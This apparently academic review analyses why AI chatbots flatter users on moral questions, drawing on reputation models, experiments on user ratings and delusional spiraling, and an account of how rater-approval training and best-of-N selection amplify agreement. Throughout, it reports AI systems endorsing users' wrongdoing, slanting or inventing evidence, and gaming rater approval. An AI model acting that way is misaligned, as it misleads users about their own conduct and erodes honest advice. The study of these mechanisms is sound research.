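The company still wants to imitate the advertised model, but it now has a reason to avoid answers that attract checks. Its new target is the advertised model's distribution of answers, reweighted by the factor exp(−D₀ × α). At the maximum checking rate that factor is about 0.09, so a surprising answer gets only about an eleventh of the weight it would have if nobody checked it. If the reweighted target has more answers near the prior than the weaker model would honestly give, the best policy must move some estimates toward the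 prior.

The more precision an advisor advertises, the more it shades its answers toward the user's view, because each check reveals more. As advertised precision approaches perfection, the advisor shades throughout any range of estimates where more surprising answers are checked more often. In the limit, if answers that match the user's view are never checked and all others sometimes are, the advisor does best by repeating her view back to her.

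Raising a model's actual precision doesn't always reduce sycophancy. When actual precision is close to zero, honest answers cluster so tightly around the prior that the company has to spread most of them out. When actual precision is close to the advertised level, a check does little harm and the company exaggerates slightly. Sycophancy is therefore rare at both extremes and can be common in between. When advertised precision is high, sycophancy is also more severe on topics where the model's remaining uncertainty is large relative to the variation in its honest answers. Cheng and Reshidi offer this as one reason sycophancy varies by subject. They cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found models more willing to adopt a user's wrong answer in international law than in elementary mathematics.

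No pattern of checking makes honesty the best strategy in this model. So a developer could stop rewarding agreement in training and still have a commercial reason to slant answers. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and doesn't test whether companies act on this reason. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a simpler cause, since the company had directly rewarded users' approval.

The theory also assumes, without explaining why, that the user checks surprising answers more often. If she only wanted an accurate estimate, this habit would be a mistake, because a bold answer is more likely to have come from the better model. The habit makes sense if she has more at stake when an answer is surprising, for instance if other people will blame her for an error only when the answer led her to depart from the status quo.

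Even when nobody chooses what to check, the advice itself can affect whether people learn how good it was. Someone who follows advice to confront her brother about a debt will find out how it goes, but if she lets the matter drop, she never learns what would have happened. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky action, which can visibly fail, or a safe one, which reveals nothing. Experts with a high reputation recommend the risky action less often, as long as failures reveal at least as much as successes do at that level of reputation. Here, concern for reputation pushes experts toward advice that nobody can prove wrong, whether or not the audience already believed it.

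### Is a moral verdict one of two answers or an estimate?

When nobody checks the answers, Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper suppresses contrary evidence and Cheng and Reshidi's company exaggerates it. Both are imitating a better source. They do opposite things because noise makes an honest newspaper contradict its readers more often than a better one would, but keeps a weaker model's honest estimates closer to the prior than a better model's.

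However, limiting experts to two possible answers doesn't guarantee conformity. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, weak experts could answer R or L, but their best guess was R whichever signal they received. Honest answers would have contradicted the audience less often than strong experts' answers did, so weak experts sometimes answered L to look strong. Conformity without feedback requires a weak source whose honest answer is its raw signal, either because the signal outweighs the prior or because the audience expects the source to report its signal.

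A moral verdict can be a choice between two sides or a judgment of how serious a wrong was. Reddit's readers pick a side, and the mother may want a yes or no because she has to decide whether to apologise. But forgetting to text about dinner is less serious than leaving a small child alone all evening, and a chatbot's reply of several paragraphs usually indicates how serious it rates the fault. The same system could therefore have an incentive to conform when a benchmark requires a one-word verdict and to exaggerate when a user asks for its full opinion.

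Suppose the mother puts her own fault at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody will check the system's answer. With Cheng and Reshidi's factor of 1.80, a system whose honest estimate is 40 would reply 56, and one whose honest estimate is 10 would reply 2. (Their model has no upper or lower limit, so it fits a bounded scale only roughly.) The reply of 2 is an exaggeration by their definition, because it is farther from the mother's view than the evidence warrants. It is also more flattering than what she believed. A test that counts any excessive reassurance as sycophancy would flag it, even though the system wasn't agreeing with her.

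Feedback on moral verdicts is rare, and the two models' predictions differ most without it. Both predict conformity, however, when people scrutinize only the answers they dislike. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper still misreports when every contrary report is checked and no agreeable ones are, and in Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking prompted by surprise turns exaggeration into conformity. Users may well treat moral verdicts this way. The mother has little reason to ask a friend about a reply that clears her, but more reason if it faults her. A friend's opinion doesn't settle the question, but Cheng and Reshidi note that the weaker advisor would still have a motive to avoid scrutiny if checks were noisy. If this is how people check, conformity is the better prediction for both forms of verdict.

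If nobody checks at all, the prediction for graded verdicts depends on how the mother imagines a good moral judge. Cheng and Reshidi's user knows how widely a good model's answers range, but the mother has no record from which to learn this for moral questions. If she thinks a wise judge often notices what the people in a quarrel have missed, a surprising answer will impress her. If she thinks wisdom is mostly common sense, she will take a surprising answer as poor judgment, and the system gains by staying close to her view.

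Asking for a degree of wrongness also doesn't ensure that the user gets one. In the model from *Professional advice*, the expert has finely graded evidence and is free to report all of it, but ends up conveying only one of two messages. A moral judge in that position could tell the mother only whether she was more or less at fault than she thinks, even if it gave her a number.

### Advisors who want to seem unprejudiced

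In the models so far, the audience doubts only the advisor's competence. But a moral verdict also gives the audience evidence about the advisor's values. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that this can silence even an advisor who has no prejudice and wants exactly what her audience wants.

In his example, a social scientist advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to fight racism. A racist advisor would oppose it whatever the evidence, so if she opposes it, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist.

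Suppose the policymaker is 90% sure that she is unprejudiced, expects an unprejudiced advisor to be honest, and knows that her evidence is right 75% of the time. He also assumes that a prejudiced advisor always opposes the policy. He later learns whether the policy was a good idea. If she opposed it and was right, his confidence that she is unprejudiced becomes

(0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.87.

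If the advisor opposed the policy and was right, her reputation is lower than before she spoke. If she opposed it and was wrong, her reputation falls to 0.69. If she recommended it, her reputation rises to 1, even if the policy turns out badly. She therefore has a better reputation after wrongly recommending the policy than after rightly opposing it. Feedback about the state can't remove this incentive, because the policymaker still doesn't learn why the advisor gave her advice.

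Morris's advisor cares about her reputation only because she expects to give advice again and wants the policymaker to listen. If future decisions matter enough to her compared with the present one, she endorses the policy whatever her evidence. The policymaker knows this and so learns nothing from the endorsement. A prejudiced advisor then gains nothing by opposing the policy, so he endorses it too, and endorsing it no longer shows that an advisor is unprejudiced. Morris proves that when the future is important enough, the advisor conveys no information in any equilibrium.

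Audiences may still benefit from paying attention to what advice reveals about character. Morris identifies two benefits: prejudiced advisors sometimes give better advice to hide their prejudice, and the audience learns which advisors to trust later. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice from unprejudiced advisors, though neither always does.

The advisor in Morris's model leans away from whatever a prejudiced advisor would recommend, not toward the audience's prior. The policymaker starts out thinking the two states equally likely, so he has no view for her to agree with. The same motive could make a moral judge contradict its user. Suppose someone asks whether it was wrong to stop speaking to an elderly parent, hopes to hear that it wasn't, and would be wary of a callous advisor. Because a callous advisor would say it was fine, an advisor that honestly thinks so has a reason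 to find fault, even though the user would have preferred the honest answer.

A concern for reputation can also push advice away from the audience's view. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) reply to Morris with a model in which unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the politically incorrect position for the sake of their reputation.

Morris's result depends on everyone knowing which way a prejudiced advisor would lean. If the audience fears two opposite prejudices equally, and there are only two possible signals, an unprejudiced advisor has no reputational reason to lie, because both answers are equally suspicious. With more than two signals, Morris expects advisors to cluster in the middle, since both kinds of prejudiced advisor favour the extremes. An AI moral judge could face such an audience if some users suspect it of excusing everything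 and others of preaching. A developer who wants to reassure both groups has a reason to train the system to give moderate verdicts even when the evidence supports a severe one or a complete acquittal.

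## Do real audiences reward agreement, and do they see through it?

Experiments and surveys show that people often think better of sources that agree with them, whether the source is a scientific study, a news channel or a chatbot, but they rarely show why. It is also unclear how much people allow for an advisor's tendency to agree with them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers know that newspapers slant their reports and discount them accordingly. Real users may do the same with a chatbot's advice and still give it a high rating.

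### Judging studies and news channels

The 1979 death-penalty experiment comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The students rated the study that supported their own view as more convincing and better done. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a similar 1993 result by Koehler, who found that scientists thought more highly of experiments whose results fitted their beliefs on a controversial issue.

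News audiences show the same pattern. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro report, nearly 30% of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News says, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals.

None of this shows whether people reward agreement because they like it or because they take it as a sign of a good source. To find out, an experimenter needs a message that people would like to believe but that gives them no information about its source.

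In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler asked people factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration. For each question, they gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was above their number or below it. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to estimate which.

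By her own estimate, a participant should expect a truthful source and a false one each to say "above" half the time, so under Bayes' rule she has no reason to trust "above" more than "below". But participants trusted the message more when it favoured their own party's position, so they were judging the source partly by whether they liked what it said.

Inference can still matter a lot outside the laboratory, where people do have prior leanings. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models people who learn which sources are accurate by comparing reports with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is slightly biased, they can come to trust the same sources to very different degrees, even if they see a wide range of sources. The result is theoretical, but it shows that a small taste for agreement and a sincere effort to judge accuracy can reinforce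 each other.

### What suppliers do about it

In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), Thaler also tested the advisor's side by matching people who sent messages with people who received them. The truth only sometimes suited the receiver's party. He paid some senders according to how truthful the receivers thought they were. These senders told the truth less often than senders without the incentive, because they sent false messages that fitted the receivers' politics. Telling receivers about the payment didn't appreciably change this. The senders had no stake in what anyone believed about the question itself, so the payment alone was enough to make them less truthful.

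Evidence from newspapers is harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign readers to them. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won almost 60% of the two-party vote in the poorest quarter of states and just over 40% in the richest. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that he received almost 90% of newspaper endorsements in the poorest quarter and less than 55% in the richest. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive. Newspapers may follow their readers, but they may also persuade them, and editors may share local opinions.

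*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) measured slant by checking whether a newspaper used phrases favoured by Republicans or Democrats in Congress, such as "death tax" or "estate tax". It estimated that readers' preferences explain roughly a fifth of the variation in slant between newspapers, and that the owner's identity explains far less. The estimate doesn't show whether readers prefer like-minded newspapers because they enjoy them or because they think them more accurate.

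A more distinctive prediction of the reputation model is that newspapers slant less where readers soon learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro review evidence that weather reporting has relatively little bias, and find that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their home teams when predicting results. Fans would presumably enjoy predictions of victory, so a taste for pleasant news can't be the only influence on columnists. But weather and sport differ from politics in other ways too. For example, a reader who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has a practical reason to want accuracy, which she may lack when reading about a foreign war.

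### Advice about real quarrels

The most direct evidence about AI moral judges comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving deception, illegality or other harm.

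A weakness of the human comparison is that most of the advice came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. The human endorsement rate for the quarrels was zero because Cheng and colleagues had chosen only posts that the forum condemned.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either sided with them or faulted them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own past. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

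In the live conversations, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In one of those experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and in another they varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

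People nevertheless thought better of the agreeable version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that participants in the live conversations rated the agreeable chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and moral character more. They showed little sign of seeing through it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical version.

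The ratings show only that people preferred agreement to condemnation. The critical chatbot had instructions to fault everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, and those people had good reason to rate it poorly. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that thought about their conflict without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agreeable version made people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been, or the critical version made them more willing.

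### Slanted advice that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no advice. Its 1,510 participants each completed 10 of 30 decision tasks, ranging from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

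The ordinary chatbot was clearly slanted, since about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If it had pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, those with opposite leanings would have moved further apart. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected them to move apart.

Instead, the conversations moved the two groups' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 standard deviations without advice. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The most sycophantic version tested, in which 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, had almost no effect on the gap, so more slant weakened the benefit but didn't drive choices apart.

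The result is less reassuring for moral advice. Eight of the tasks involved moral or social concerns, such as how much to give away or whether to cooperate with a partner. On those tasks, the estimated convergence was 0.07 standard deviations (standard error 0.07). This estimate is compatible with no effect, but it also doesn't differ significantly from the estimate for the other tasks. None of the eight tasks asked participants whether they had treated somebody badly. Conlon and Schwardmann say that slanted advice may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and cite Cheng and colleagues' work on conflicts as suggestive evidence.

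The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices unchanged but made them more confident in those choices. After talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were that the right choice lay on their own side, compared with people who had no advice. On tasks without a correct answer, it also raised confidence in the final decision more than the ordinary chatbot did.

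### How a user can subtract the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a simple model of two users who expect some flattery. Suppose the users are deciding how much to give to charity, and one thinks the best gift is £60 while the other thinks it is £20. The chatbot's own evidence points to some amount s. The chatbot balances reporting s accurately against leaning toward the user's view, and the best compromise is to shift s by a fixed amount β. It therefore recommends s + β to the user who leans high and s − β to the user who leans low.

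Each user knows the average slant of such chatbots, written β̄, and subtracts it before using the advice. Each then takes a weighted average of the corrected figure and her own prior estimate. If w is the weight on the advice, and Δμ is the gap between the two priors, the gap changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ].

Say the chatbot's evidence points to £40, both users expect a slant of £10, and w is one half. If the actual slant is £10, the chatbot recommends £50 to one user and £30 to the other. Both users correct their figure to £40 and settle on £50 and £30, so the gap between them falls from £40 to £20. If the actual slant is £25, it recommends £65 and £15, which they correct only to £55 and £25. They settle on £57.50 and £22.50, so the gap falls only to £35.

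This matches the experiment in several respects. Ordinary advice brings people's beliefs closer together, unexpected extra slant weakens the effect, and people who underestimate the slant converge less. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this is because frequent users know better what to expect.

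But convergence alone doesn't show that users were subtracting any slant from the advice. In the example, users who expected no slant would take £50 and £30 at face value and settle on £55 and £25, so the gap between them would still fall from £40 to £30. Such users would move apart only if the slant were more than half the distance between their priors. The ordinary chatbot may not have been slanted enough for that, since more than a third of its considerations opposed the user's leaning. Frequent users may also have converged more because they gave the advice more weight, and they did rate the conversations as much more useful.

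Even users who know the average slant lose something in the model if they can't tell how slanted their own chatbot is. The weight w is

w = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_a² + σ_β²),

where σ_u² is the variance of the user's prior, σ_a² is the variance of the error in the chatbot's evidence, and σ_β² is the variance of the slant between chatbots. If the first two are equal and every chatbot has the same slant, the user gives the advice a weight of one half. If the slant varies as much as the evidence does, the weight falls to one third. She isn't misled on average, but she learns less.

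The subtraction works neatly because the advice is a number and the slant moves every number by the same amount. A verdict of "not at fault" can't be corrected this way. Suppose the mother who went out without making dinner knows that her chatbot clears 90% of people who are blameless and also 50% of those who are at fault. If she is 80% sure she was blameless, being told she was not at fault should raise this only to 88%. The same reply from a chatbot that cleared just 10% of people who were at fault would have raised it to 97%. She is right to discount the slanted reply, but that can't recover what the better chatbot would have told her, because the slant has merged two different findings into one report, as it did in Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper.

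### What happens in a long conversation?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a model that also has rational users. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

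In their model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true and starts at 50% on each. In every round, she states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary. π is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

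A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on a claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each time the chatbot supports it. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim after twelve more messages supporting it than supporting the true one. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

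Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the model, when the user states the false claim, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can support it whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence happens to point the wrong way, which is 64% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, she states it often enough that she will, on average, hear more true facts for it than against it.

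Chandra and colleagues next gave the user the kind of awareness that Conlon and Schwardmann assume. This user knows the chatbot's strategy but not its value of π, which she estimates during the conversation. If she knew that a truthful chatbot took her side whenever it could, she would multiply the odds on her claim by only about 1.3 when it agreed with her. Disagreement from such a chatbot is stronger evidence, so she would then divide the odds by 2.25. In the simulations, informed users reached false certainty far less often than users without this knowledge at every level of π. But when the chatbot could invent evidence and π was between 0.1 and 0.5, informed users still reached false certainty more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels of π, they tended to notice the flattery.

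The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Conlon and Schwardmann average over all users, while Chandra and colleagues count those who become confident in a false claim. A general bound on Bayesian learning limits how many such users there can be. If a user starts at even odds and correctly understands what the chatbot might be doing, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of π that she considered possible. (This is a new calculation, not a figure that Chandra and colleagues published.) Even at a much lower rate, a product with a billion users could mislead a great many people.

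The experiment can't rule out such cases either, because its conversations lasted about three minutes. Real people also don't always act on their suspicions. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but continued to spiral. They also cite studies in which some users who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

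### When the missing evidence leaves no trace

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested people in a situation where slant is especially hard to notice. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave participants another sequence that was meant to fit the true rule.

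Someone who had guessed "goes up by two" could learn that she was wrong from 2, 8, 14, but not from 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the true rule. Among the 557 participants, 29.5% of those who got random even numbers found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot was told to choose sequences that fitted their guess and 5.9% of those whose chatbot had no special instructions about choosing sequences. By the third round, people who got random sequences had lost 57 points of confidence on a 100-point scale, while those with the chatbot without special instructions had gained about 5.

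Batista and Griffiths explain this by describing a user who treats each example as a fair sample from the world, when the chatbot has generated it from her own hypothesis. On average, a group of such users gets no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in her first guess because every example fits it.

The discounting model can explain this case only if participants made a very large mistake about the slant. Someone who knew that the chatbot had picked a sequence to match her guess should have gained no confidence from it, yet participants who got such sequences gained 9.5 points on average. They had little chance to know better, because they couldn't tell from a sequence like 8, 10, 12 how the chatbot had chosen it, and they had only three rounds to notice a pattern. The effect also didn't require the flattery that people associate with sycophancy. A version told to validate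 participants enthusiastically, with no instructions about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, higher than the uninstructed chatbot's.

In the puzzle, unlike in ordinary advice, the chatbot gave people only examples. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot also raised objections and supplied facts, and choices converged more in conversations with more of them. People can apparently use contrary evidence even when a chatbot surrounds it with support, but they can't easily correct for evidence they never see. A moral conversation may or may not include contrary evidence. A chatbot that takes the mother's side but mentions that her child had been waiting for dinner gives her something to weigh. In an exploratory analysis, however, Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeable chatbot was less likely than the critical one to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

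### Discounting advice without marking it down

An advisor's incentive depends on how people rate it, and people can correct for slant in the advice without rating the advisor lower. Maier and colleagues asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters would carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money.

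The chatbot affirmed what the participant proposed in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Participants noticed this, rating the chatbot's advice as more aligned with their initial opinion and more reassuring about it. They also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. Within each kind of advisor, participants rated those they saw as more agreeable as less manipulative, with correlations of about −0.4. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

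The correlation doesn't establish that agreement made advisors seem less manipulative. People who already trusted an advisor may have been more likely to see its advice as agreeable, and an advisor who pressed someone to give more may have deserved the lower rating. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, which may explain some of the trust in it. Still, these participants could see that an advisor was agreeing with them, and they showed no sign of counting this against it.

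There seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. Cheng and colleagues' result seems to point the other way, but they compared a supportive chatbot with a condemning one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. Ratings could rise steeply as an advisor moves from criticism to support, then level off or fall slightly once the support becomes excessive. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit that pattern, since their accurate assistant scored worst and their flattering ones did no better than the ordinary model.

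If so, developers who follow users' ratings would have little reason to keep making their systems more flattering. Tests of existing models are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more support than opposition, but this slant had shown no significant trend since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the level users like best.

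That level is still slanted. The experiment had no balanced chatbot that raised as many considerations against the user's leaning as for it, so it can't show what a developer would lose in ratings by offering one. Raters also marked down excessive agreement by only a few hundredths of a point, which gives a developer almost no reason to remove it.

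## How does training on rater approval reproduce the incentive?

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper suppresses contrary evidence because it foresees how readers will judge it. An AI system can learn to do the same without that foresight. Training makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters approved of, so if raters approve of agreement, the system comes to agree more often.

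The system is otherwise in much the same position as the newspaper, since a rater judges its answer before finding out whether it was correct. She may choose the agreeable answer because it pleases her or because she takes agreement as a sign of competence, but the training data record the same choice either way.

However, the newspaper faces a limit that the AI system may not. If newspapers suppressed too much contrary evidence, readers would start to treat a contrary report as a sign of quality. A reward model does not adjust in this way, because the developer fits it to choices that raters have already made. It gives an agreeing answer the same score however common such answers become. Disagreement can become more valuable as it gets rarer only if the developer collects new ratings from raters who have noticed the change.

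Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) tested whether models agree with users more when told that the users will see the reply. They gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, factual multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistake shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, although separate checks showed that the models could tell the two audiences apart.

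The same false claim influenced the models more when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source. This suggests that the models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. Training on approval may still have taught them to do so, since the experiment shows only how finished models behave. The company that trains a model can also have a reputation to protect, which Cheng and Reshidi showed can make sycophancy profitable even when nobody rewards agreement.

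### From choices to scores

A reward model turns raters' choices into scores. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference in scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If they choose A 60% of the time, A scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

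Shapira and colleagues use this to work out when training on raters' choices increases sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Comparing two endorsements, or two corrections, reveals nothing about whether raters favour endorsing over correcting. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can do that. For each prompt x, Shapira and colleagues therefore define the mixed-pair bias statistic:

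B(x) = average of ln[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

The average covers mixed pairs drawn from the answers the model gives before this stage of training. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, B(x) equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. If the fit is imperfect, a large positive B(x) still guarantees that this difference is positive, but a small positive B(x) doesn't.

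The statistic measures a bias toward whoever wrote the prompt, not toward one side of a dispute. It could be positive both when the mother who went out without making dinner writes the prompt and when her angry teenager does. A developer therefore can't remove the bias just by including equal numbers of mothers and teenagers in the data.

### How training enlarges a small preference

In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains the model to score highly without moving too far from where it started. A larger training strength, β, allows a larger departure. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

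Suppose the mother was in fact at fault, and the starting model wrongly clears her 30% of the time. Raters prefer the answer that clears her in 60% of comparisons, so it scores higher by ln 1.5. Training at strength β multiplies the odds of clearing her by 1.5^β:

odds of clearing her = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5^β

These figures are a new calculation, not an example that Shapira and colleagues published. The model clears her about 39% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 76% at β = 5. Raters preferred this wrong answer only 60% of the time, so at β = 5 the model gives it more often than they chose it. This happens because training pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer instead of matching the proportions in which raters chose. The model would give that answer every time if nothing held it near its starting point.

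The general result covers answers with any mixture of scores. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × score)) / average of e^(β × score),

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have the higher average value of e^(β × score). At β = 1 in the example, that value is 1.5 for agreeing answers if it is 1 for corrections. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points.

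When training is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score. When training is stronger, the best answers of each kind matter more than the average ones. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is so gushing that it beats a correction only 1% of the time, while the other nine win 60% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B(x) is about −0.09, because a lopsided loss lowers their average score much more than a narrow win raises it. Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. By β = 1, however, agreement would rise from 30% to 37%, because training would have almost eliminated the gushing answers and made the other agreeing ones more common. Raters who dislike blatant flattery can thus still produce a system that agrees more often, but with less blatant flattery.

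The starting model's confidence also matters. If it had cleared the mother only 1% of the time, the same 60% preference would raise this to 3% at β = 3. Training has the most room to increase agreement where the model has no firm answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) suggests where that might be. When users stated plain falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed less than 6% of the time. On questions such as whether cats are better than dogs, it agreed with either side an average of 93% of the time. Many quarrels over who was in the wrong probably lie between these two cases.

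### Choosing the best-liked answer or the best-liked model

Approval can have the same effect without any further training. In a method called best-of-N, the system drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here, not the size of the gap.

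Suppose, in the example, that every answer clearing the mother scores slightly above every answer faulting her. The system then faults her only if all N drafts do. It clears her 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight. These figures would be the same if raters had preferred the agreeing answers 51% of the time instead of 60%. In practice the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so agreement would rise more slowly with N.

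A company that tries several finished models on users and releases the one they like best is also choosing the best of N. Suppose it has eight candidates whose agreeableness follows a bell curve, and the correlation between agreeableness and approval is 0.5. On average, the released model will be about 0.7 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical candidate, even if nobody trained any of them on approval.

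*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that can fill this role by predicting how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rates. The paper recommends using the score to decide which changes to release, but only alongside checks on factuality and other qualities, because the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

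User approval was only one influence on the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. How a model changes depends on the weighted total. Suppose the original signals scored corrections 0.2 higher than agreement with a false belief. Training at β = 3 would then reduce agreement from 30% to 19%. Adding a thumbs-up signal that favours agreement by 0.405 would make the total favour agreement by 0.205, and the same training would raise agreement from 30% to 44%.

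OpenAI hasn't published figures like these, but they fit its early assessment that the thumbs-up signal helped weaken the main reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when trial users like the model.

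### Do raters' choices favour agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

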